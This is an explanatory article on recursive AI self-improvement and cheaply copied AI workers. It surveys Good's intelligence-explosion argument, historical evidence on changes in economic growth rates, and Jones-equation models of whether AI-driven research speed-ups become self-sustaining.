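# Self-Improving and Cheaply Copied AI: Growth, Jobs, the Pace of AI Progress and Safety

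## What self-improving and copied AI systems are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. They write code for training new models, run experiments and search for more efficient algorithms. A company can also run many copies of one trained system at once, which it cannot do with a skilled employee. Some researchers expect AI research to become a few times faster and then stay at that pace. Others expect each improvement to bring the next one sooner, so that progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a rough calculation from the available data and concluded that this feedback is still too weak for such acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

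### Good's argument

The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described how this could happen in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). People would build a machine as intelligent as a gifted child, educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

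Good's better-known version appeared in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". In steps, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that a machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine can do the same in its turn.
5. An "intelligence explosion" therefore follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

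Good did not spell out the repetition in step 4, but Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument needs it. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it does not follow from repetition alone, which yields a series of ever better machines without determining how much better each one is or how long it takes to design. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, better designers may barely keep progress going, or may not be able to sustain it.

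In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also shows that the thesis could fail if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence allowed only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would then be more intelligent than its designer, but none would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point.

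In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) compares the problem to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. He recounts that in the first human-made reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died away. The comparison is only an illustration, but it shows that Good's conclusion depends on a quantity that somebody has to measure.

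Indirect evidence is mixed. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, which condenses a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites findings that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Part of that pattern may come from how progress is measured. Chess ratings, for example, use a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply the odds of winning. Chalmers argues more generally that almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument works has a rescaled version on which it fails. On the other side, Yudkowsky notes that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. However, natural selection is a poor model of a research laboratory, and neither observation measures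 how much faster a better AI researcher finds the next improvement, which is what the argument depends on.

### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The phrase "recursive self-improvement", often shortened to RSI, came later than the argument. Cunningham and colleagues say Yudkowsky popularised it from 2001 onwards and plausibly coined it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes his early definition as requiring that the improvement expand a system's capacity to improve, so a chess program that only gets better at chess does not qualify.

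A few years later, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky defended a narrow reading of the term. His post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) applies it to an AI that rewrites its own source code. The post excludes the invention of farming, even though farming fed more inventors, because human brains stayed much the same. Hanson had used "recursion" for something far more common, where growth in one thing helps a second thing grow, which in turn helps the first.

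Many recent authors no longer require a self-improving program to edit itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" as purely structural and uses recursive self-improvement (RSI) to mean that AI helps with its own research and development, and that the resulting systems help still more. Ord uses the term very inclusively, even for cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon taper off. The AI company Anthropic uses a much stricter definition in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported Anthropic's "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research and had called that process recursive self-improvement. The same facts can therefore support the claim that RSI has begun or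 the claim that it has not, depending on the definition.

In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the research that makes later AI systems better, with or without human help. This sense is more useful for weighing evidence because it applies whatever the outcome. Stronger claims need separate terms. A speed-up is how many times faster progress is than in some earlier period, and it may stay constant. A self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps getting faster without growth in any outside input, such as people or chips. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that carries AI far beyond human ability in a short time. Cunningham and colleagues use that last term more strictly, for capability that becomes infinite at a finite date. Good used it more loosely. In a note to the 1962 essay, "explosive" means only far faster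 than ever before in any science, so a large one-time speed-up would qualify.

### What goes into a new system, and how AI can improve it

Building a new AI system takes people, data and computing power, which the field calls "compute". Researchers propose a change, such as to a model's structure or the way it learns, and test it in small training runs and other experiments, which use experimental compute. Changes that work go into the main training run, which uses training compute and a great deal of data. This run produces a trained model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers. Running the model uses inference compute. Once models do research themselves, inference compute is also an input to building the next system, alongside human labour.

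Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, researchers at the institute Forethought, distinguish three routes by which AI could improve AI. Their paper *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) treats each as a feedback loop:

- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms, so that the same chips achieve more. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computation needed to reach a given ability halves. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700, taking the performance of GPT-2, an early language model, as the fixed target.
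- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips, which manufacturers then have to make.
- **Chip production.** AI helps to make more chips, which in the end means building more factories.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software loop first. That loop is also the fastest, since its main delay is training a new model. They expect chip production to come last, with the longest delays, because factories take time to build. If software improvements alone stalled, the slower loops could still drive an acceleration. They estimate that each loop could raise the effective amount of computation by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it meets physical limits, but this estimate is little guide to how fast the increase would be.

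Small examples of the software route already exist. Ord lists AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. But *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that AI agents make training and inference more efficient while the efficiency of the research behind those gains stays fixed. Improvement becomes recursive only when the gains feed back into the research.

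### Why copying differs from hiring

A firm that wants a second expert must find or train another person, whose education takes as long as the first one's did. An AI developer pays for training once per model. Each further copy costs only the computation to run it, and starts work with everything the original learned in training. An AI worker is one running copy doing a job.

Ord explains that modellers calculate the total amount of AI labour by multiplying the amount of computation by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI workers, and the computation each worker needs is then halved. The same chips can now run 2,000. If the workers are researchers, the company has doubled its research staff without hiring anyone or adding chips, and the larger staff can look for the next saving. Copying therefore strengthens the software loop even when the new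 workers are no cleverer than the old ones.

Copying would matter even if AI never improved itself. Yudkowsky describes a 1998 model by Hanson in which computers do skilled labour by running software that emulates human brains. Hanson concluded that the world economy would double in a matter of months, even though no machine in the model is more intelligent than a person.

Copies are cheap, but they are not free, and each one may add less than a full researcher's worth of progress. Two researchers working at the same time usually achieve less than twice as much as one, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Copies of a single model may duplicate more than people do, since they all share the same training. Copies also need chips to run, so a company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers, running the experiments those researchers propose and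 training the next model.

### Three shapes of growth

Yudkowsky's 2008 post explains the effect of feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows by the same amount every year, which is constant growth. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the investment grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, and each doubling takes as long as the last. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

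Chalmers quotes an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996, and later stopped endorsing, that shows how extreme this can become. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time. Once computers are the researchers, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months. An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Mathematicians call the point where speed becomes infinite a singularity. A singularity in a model is a sign that the model stops applying before that point, because something physical gets in the way. Ord stresses that there can be no singularity unless the generation time, which is the time one round of AI improving AI takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero.

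In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the shape of growth that feedback produces depends on how much the rate of new improvements rises when the technology gets 1% better. If the rate rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, growth gradually fades.

### The part that does not speed up

Even very capable AI may not speed up every part of a project. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80% of the work instantly but doesn't speed up the rest. The project still takes 20 days, so improving AI at that 80% can't make the project more than five times faster. Engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law. The remaining 20 days of work are a bottleneck, which is an input or task that limits the overall result because more of the other inputs or tasks can't replace it.

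Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks: human judgement about which ideas to pursue, good data, and computation for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. None of these limits the speedup permanently. If AI takes over half of the remaining 20 days of work, the limit doubles from five times to ten. Researchers can also sometimes work around a shortage, for instance by thinking longer and running fewer experiments.

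The share also has to be a share of the whole job of research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. But writing code is only part of research, and choosing problems remained a bottleneck, according to the survey.

### Four questions and the evidence for them

Self-improvement and copying raise several separate questions. Would they raise economic growth permanently, temporarily or hardly at all? What happens to human jobs and wages when an employer can add a worker for the price of some computation? How quickly would AI itself improve, and how long would takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it) last? Could safety research, companies and governments keep up? Ord thinks faster AI progress would probably speed up the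 creation of risks more than the work of reducing them.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising code, from broad ones that matter across the economy. AI could improve rapidly in narrow capabilities while output and employment barely change.

The evidence on these questions comes from several kinds of sources. Economic history covers thousands of years and can show whether growth has changed pace before, but it includes no period when workers could be copied. Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions, and records of past research help to estimate the values those models use, especially how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Controlled tests compare AI and human researchers on the same tasks. AI companies can observe the feedback loop directly, but outsiders have trouble checking what they report. National statistics on output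 and employment are easier to check but slow to show a change. Forecasters have to combine this evidence with their own judgement, and they differ widely on how much weight each part deserves.

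## Whether economic growth has changed pace before

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Before the Industrial Revolution a doubling took centuries, and among hunter-gatherers it may have taken hundreds of thousands of years. There are two ways to describe this speed-up. The world economy may have passed through a few stages, each with its own steady growth rate, with a one-time jump in growth between them. Or growth may have sped up all along in a self-sustaining way, because a bigger economy finds new ideas faster. Anyone who believes the second account has to explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady for two centuries.

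### Hanson's sequence of stages

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) argues that the world economy has grown in stages. Robin Hanson started with estimates of world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred from population. When nearly everyone lives close to subsistence, population is a fair guide to output. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for the time before 10,000 BC with newer ones, based partly on genetic evidence. This gave him 54 data points over two million years.

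Hanson then fitted curves made up of several exponentials, each growing by its own fixed percentage a year. The slowest-growing one is the largest at first, until a faster one overtakes it. When he simply added the exponentials together, he needed four to fit the data, and one of them matched no obvious period of history. He preferred a version with three, in which one stage can blend gradually into the next.

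| Stage | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unexplained | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The 6.3-year doubling time is the pace that industry would reach at the end of a long transition, whose midpoint Hanson put in 2020. His later article, *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), used the observed figure of about 15 years and concluded that each new stage had grown between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. After another jump of that size, the world economy would double every week to every month.

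This extrapolation rests on very few cases. Economic history has two such transitions, to farming and to industry. Hanson got a third by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier stage, although brain size is not output. His preferred version puts the next doubling time at 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, but the simple sum puts it anywhere from 18 days to four years. The date of the next transition is at least as uncertain. If stages last for similar amounts of growth, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996, but counting the growth differently moves it to between 2067 and 2120.

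Hanson also checked how well each curve, fitted only to data up to 1900, would have forecast the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold, compared with forecasts of 35-fold from the simple sum and only 22-fold from the preferred version. The preferred version also implied that doubling times would keep shortening from about 15 years towards 6.3, but the doubling after 2000 took 19 years.

Hanson's account of why jumps happen may be more useful than his forecast. A new way of growing might need an economy of a certain size or density, or a technology that is still too expensive. It would exist on a small scale long before it noticeably affected total output. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, a time when world output took about a century to double. Most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them,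 and very few speed up the rest of the economy. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson argued that the next jump would have to come from something that replaces or greatly improves human labour, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Farming, energy and transport are each too small a share of the economy for even a spectacular improvement to matter much.

### Kremer and Roodman on continuous acceleration

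In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) explained the long speed-up in growth without dividing it into stages. He began with the fact that the cost of finding an idea doesn't depend on how many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

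The second half of the model comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less food than the last, and population grows only until incomes fall back to the level where births just balance deaths. Better technology lets the same land support more people. Population therefore grows in step with technology, which in turn grows faster the more people there are. In the simplest version,

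growth rate of population = g × population / (1 − α),

where g is each person's research productivity and α is the elasticity of output with respect to labour. A population twice as large grows twice as fast.

Kremer compared this with population estimates going back a million years. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was about 2%. Over the whole record, each extra billion people was associated with roughly half a percentage point more growth a year.

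Kremer also ran a test that did not depend on dates. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. Larger regions had started with more people, so by his theory they should have advanced faster. By 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer put the odds of that order arising by chance at 1 in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. His simple equation also predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated 0.36.

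Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), uses output instead of population and fits an equation in which random shocks such as plagues carry forward into later growth. The output series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. An exponent in the equation measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If it were zero, growth would be exponential. Roodman estimated 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half.

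He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories, and actual history stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. When he projected the same equation forward, output became infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't believe this will happen, but he takes it as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. He had good reason to be cautious, because a similar extrapolation had already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve for population and forecast, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

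The equation also fails to fit two periods. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far higher than earlier history implied, so the Industrial Revolution looks like more than an ordinary fluctuation. Since 1990, output has been lower than predicted. The equation also describes the size of the human economy much better than it describes living standards. When Roodman applied it to output per person, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC.

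### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the data behind both views, including archaeological series that he believed economists had not yet used. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He found that the most reliable datasets are weak evidence against a long, smooth acceleration in growth. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains that rise at least as well as a long acceleration does.

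Hanson's figures have similar problems. One of his two prehistoric data points, a population of half a million, comes from a 1984 calculation. Roodman noticed that multiplying the land area by the population density in that calculation gives almost ten million.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted much of this. If the estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent speed-up between the ancient and medieval periods can disappear. But he thought that losing those data should make people more uncertain rather than persuade them that growth came in stages. A curve with three separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers than Roodman's equation, so it ought to fit better, but Christiano thought it fitted the relatively reliable data since 1500 badly.

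In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy, as Kremer found for population. Growth accelerates if it rises with size at all. Roodman was open to the idea that acceleration comes in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. He had also tried raising and lowering the ancient figures by their estimated margins of error, and his median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But he shifted all the ancient figures in the same direction each time, so this doesn't test the effect of errors in different directions.

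Garfinkel's criticism is strong enough to rule out using the ancient record to tell whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. It does not affect the evidence that growth sped up in modern times. Kremer cites growth in income per person rising from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, an estimate that does not depend on guesses about prehistoric populations.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

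Since then, growth in the richest countries has hardly changed. According to Roodman, output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a period that includes the arrival of railways, electricity and computers. Hanson found that no single technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003. Poorer countries have grown faster, but largely by catching up with richer ones. The steadiness of growth through earlier transformative inventions is a serious objection to expecting AI to bring a new stage.

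Kremer's model contains a possible explanation. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, more ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more children. Eventually technology improved faster than population could grow, and incomes rose. Richer parents then had fewer children, partly because higher wages meant they gave up more income to spend time raising them, and partly because they invested more in each child's education. Births worldwide fell from almost five per woman in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. More output no longer led to more people and, through them, to more inventors.

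Roodman illustrates the full loop with a small example. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four inputs double, output quadruples, because twice the workers, machines and skills double it and better technology doubles it again. If people reinvest in the same way, the larger output raises each input from two units to six, and output grows from 4 to 36. That is ninefold growth, compared with fourfold in the first round. The acceleration disappears if labour and technology grow at a fixed rate, as they do in Robert Solow's standard growth model.

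The missing link does not fully explain why growth has been steady. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without an obvious drop in economic growth per person. Richer societies spend more on research, which may have made up for slower population growth and for ideas becoming harder to find. Roodman concedes that steady growth has no explanation as simple as the one for acceleration.

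### How copied workers could restore the loop

AI workers would give the economy another way to turn output into researchers. A richer economy can buy more chips and use them to run more copies of a trained model, without waiting for children to grow up and go through school. Ord explains that better algorithms also allow the same chips to run more AI researchers. Rising incomes led people to have fewer children, but there is no similar reason for them to reduce the number of chips.

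Electricity and computers did not break the steady trend of growth near 2%. They made each worker more productive, but people still had to do the remaining work, and there was no way to manufacture more people. AI workers could be copied, which is the best reason to think AI could break the trend. This applies only if they can do whole jobs. If research still depends on a few human judgements, those judgements will limit its pace, and AI may only keep growth near 2%, as earlier inventions did.

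Hanson saw that copying mattered before capable AI models existed. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he guessed that the first copy of an emulated brain might cost millions of dollars and the millionth copy might cost thousands or less. He argued that growth would speed up because firms could make workers quickly and the cost of computing was falling much faster than the economy was growing.

Restoring the loop still doesn't guarantee acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of acceleration depend on a narrow assumption, because growth eventually settles down if returns to the inputs that people can accumulate diminish even slightly.

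### Tests for a distinct stage

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that a claim of this kind has to name a quantity, hold that its growth accelerates, and hold that this leads to a break in human history. Output per person in the richest countries is a better quantity than world output, which also rises when poor countries catch up. Four tests would then separate a new stage from another useful technology:

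- **A lasting change in the growth rate.** Output per person in the richest countries grows by at least 4% a year for ten years. Recoveries and investment booms can produce a few fast years, but not a decade of them. The bar is modest, since growth per person roughly quadrupled during the nineteenth century. AI fails the test if firms have used it widely for a decade and growth is still near 2%.
- **Labour that firms can produce like capital.** Firms add AI workers for whole jobs, and output rises about as much as it would with more employees, while human working hours stay flat. If extra copies soon add little because people remain the scarce input, AI is a tool and the test fails.
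- **A working link from output to ideas.** Higher output pays for more AI researchers, and technology then improves faster. The link is broken if research capacity multiplies and the pace of improvement stays the same.
- **Spread beyond one sector.** The fast-growing part keeps its pace as it becomes a large share of the economy. In an example of Christiano's, an automated sector that doubles every one to two years adds about five percentage points to yearly growth once it reaches a tenth of the economy, and about ten points a year or two later. Most fast sectors have slowed down well before that.

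The 4% and ten-year thresholds are judgements, and a slow transition like the industrial one might not meet them at first. An economy could also pass all four tests and then settle at a new steady growth rate, as happened after industrialisation. For the acceleration to be self-sustaining, each doubling of output would also have to come sooner than the last, without any growth in the human workforce.

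## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

To test whether progress would accelerate by itself, most of the recent models of AI research use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wrote it for human researchers, and in it, growth slows if their number stays constant. If AI workers replace the researchers, the equation can produce a slowdown, steady exponential growth or a singularity, depending on two numbers.

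### Jones's equation

In the equation, the pace of progress depends on how many people do research and on how much they have already discovered:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, which in models of AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures crowding, the loss from duplicated work and coordination. Doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress if λ = 1, but would multiply it by only 1.68 if λ = 0.75 and 1.19 if λ = 0.25.

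The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

At β = 0.5, with the same staff, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%, so the next doubling takes 1.41 times as long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy, one-time gains that AI developers have already used up. They have removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

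Steady growth therefore needs an ever larger research workforce. In the long run, technology's growth rate is λ/β times that of the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this to the whole economy with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so if research effort grows at 4% a year, technology grows at 1.25%. Growth accelerates so easily in Kremer's simplest model of population and technology because it is the special case where λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that researchers don't crowd one another and ideas don't get harder to find.

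### Replacing people with AI workers

Now suppose that AI can do every part of AI research and that the stock of chips stays the same. The number of AI researchers is then computation, C, times efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

and, after dividing by A again,

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

A better algorithm now lets the same chips run more researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by A^λ. But it also leaves those researchers harder problems, which divides the growth rate by A^β. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

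The usual way to write this condition is r > 1, where r = λ/β, the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers, which is more than enough for the next doubling. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) arrives at the same condition and calls the model "highly simplistic". One simplification is that the number of chips stays fixed. This makes acceleration look less likely than it is, because real companies keep adding chips, partly with the money that better AI earns them.

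Ord uses r for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the values differ above and below it, so a reader can't use a value of r from one paper directly in another paper's formula.

The condition does not depend on C or δ. At λ = 0.75, doubling the chips that run AI researchers makes progress 1.68 times as fast from then on, but if progress was already slowing down, it will still slow down. A company that replaced a few thousand people with a million AI researchers could get a large speed-up that day without a self-sustaining acceleration, because r could still be below 1.

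### An example with doubling times

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and β is 0.5. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r = λ/β | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exponent 1 + λ − β, which Ord calls r | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.84 | 1 | 1.19 |
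| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| First ten doublings together | 31 months | 60 months | 148 months |
| All doublings together | 38 months | no limit | no limit |

At λ = 0.75, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 38 months, when the model reaches a singularity. Efficiency takes 31 months to rise a thousandfold and less than six more to rise a thousandfold again. The forecast date of the singularity therefore depends mainly on the early, slower doublings. The model is least believable in the last few months, when efficiency rises fastest.

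The difference between the outer columns comes entirely from how much AI researchers get in each other's way. Published central estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 4, on both sides of the threshold. The pace also depends on more than r. With λ = 1 and β = 0.67, r is again 1.5, but the doublings take 29 months in total instead of 38.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold without exponents. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If each needs only one and a half times as many, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all of them fit into eight months. What matters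 is whether the work needed for a doubling itself more than doubles. (The example leaves out crowding, so its ratios are not comparable with those in the table.)

AI progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Forethought considers a case with r = 0.7 in which AI software takes one month to double for the first time. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, yet the software improves roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year. The slowdown might not matter much to a company or government during that year.

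*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds that diverting a constant share of AI researchers to other work, such as safety research, only postpones the singularity. In the example with λ = 0.75, diverting half of them would move it from 38 months to about 63. Replacing the singularity with exponential growth would require diverting a rising share as AI improves. With r at about 1.39, the paper's central value, that share would have to reach 47% once AI was ten times as capable as today and 85% once it was a thousand times as capable.

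### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In Jones's equation, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. Economists usually raise A to a fixed power, and any power above 1, even 1.001, makes A infinite at a finite date. But other functions also rise faster than A itself. His main example is

dA/dt = A × log A

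Here the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A grows, but by less for each additional unit of A. A grows as a double exponential (its exponent grows exponentially) and stays finite at every date.

Suppose that A starts at 2 and that its first doubling again takes six months. The next three doublings take about 3.5, 2.5 and 1.9 months. Ten doublings take 21 months in total, a hundred take 40, and a thousand take 60. The doubling times shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without bound, so A stays finite at every date. For the first ten doublings, this curve is still well ahead of the one in the table that reaches a singularity. The absence of a singularity is therefore no reason to expect slow progress.

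This kind of growth would occur if each AI researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from each other's work. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, preferred the same equation for a similar reason, despite his association with the word "singularity". Ord concedes that the range of such equations is narrow, and that growth would fall outside it if researchers duplicated a little of each other's work or new ideas became a little harder to find. The range is much wider when the model includes the time that each round of improvement takes.

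### Why generation time matters

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain in efficiency immediately adds researchers. In practice, gains come in rounds, because researchers must build each improvement into a new system and test it before that system can help them. This is why Ord emphasizes generation time, the length of one round, so heavily.

A singularity is impossible if every round takes the same time, or if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. In both cases, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount to A. For A to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds have to finish before it, so their length has to fall towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. This happens if each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. But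 if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity.

The size of each improvement has surprisingly little effect on whether there is a singularity. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth round takes 1/n of the starting time, and there is no singularity. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to A, but its length falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and there is a singularity. Generation time, the length of each round, also differs from doubling time. If the improvement per round keeps growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while each round still takes six months.

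Training a large model is the most obvious limit on generation time. In the table's first column, the thirteenth doubling would take about three weeks. If developers need three months to train and test a new model, they can't use a gain from those three weeks to find the next one unless they can add it to the model already running. Forethought points out that better algorithms also make training more efficient, so training runs could become shorter as AI improves. But a company can instead use the saving to train a larger model, which takes just as long, and developers have generally preferred more capable models to cheaper ones.

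Experiments also limit how fast research can go, because some of their computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods make a single experiment shorter. Some rounds of improvement already take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Others take decades, such as designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of gains soon if the model inside stays the same.

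If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, and each generation improves AI by the same proportion, progress would go through four phases. It would start at the pace human researchers can manage, speed up as AI shortened the generations, settle into a much faster exponential once generation time reached its minimum, and level off as improvements ran out. During the second phase, progress would look like the start of a singularity. This seems more plausible than the picture in the table, because no process has to become infinitely fast. It still includes a period of self-sustaining acceleration, and Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up alone would put a decade of progress into each year.

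### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. At λ = 0.75, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 32,000 times as fast, so a year of research would take 17 minutes. The economist Phil Trammell, of the research group Epoch AI, rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), using the example of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

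In ordinary production, a firm with twice the workers, machines and land can at least double its output by repeating what it already does, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one would have.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology to the model. It covers whatever helps people or AI systems divide research into separate tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Examples include accurate simulators, which let engineers test many changes to a factory at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

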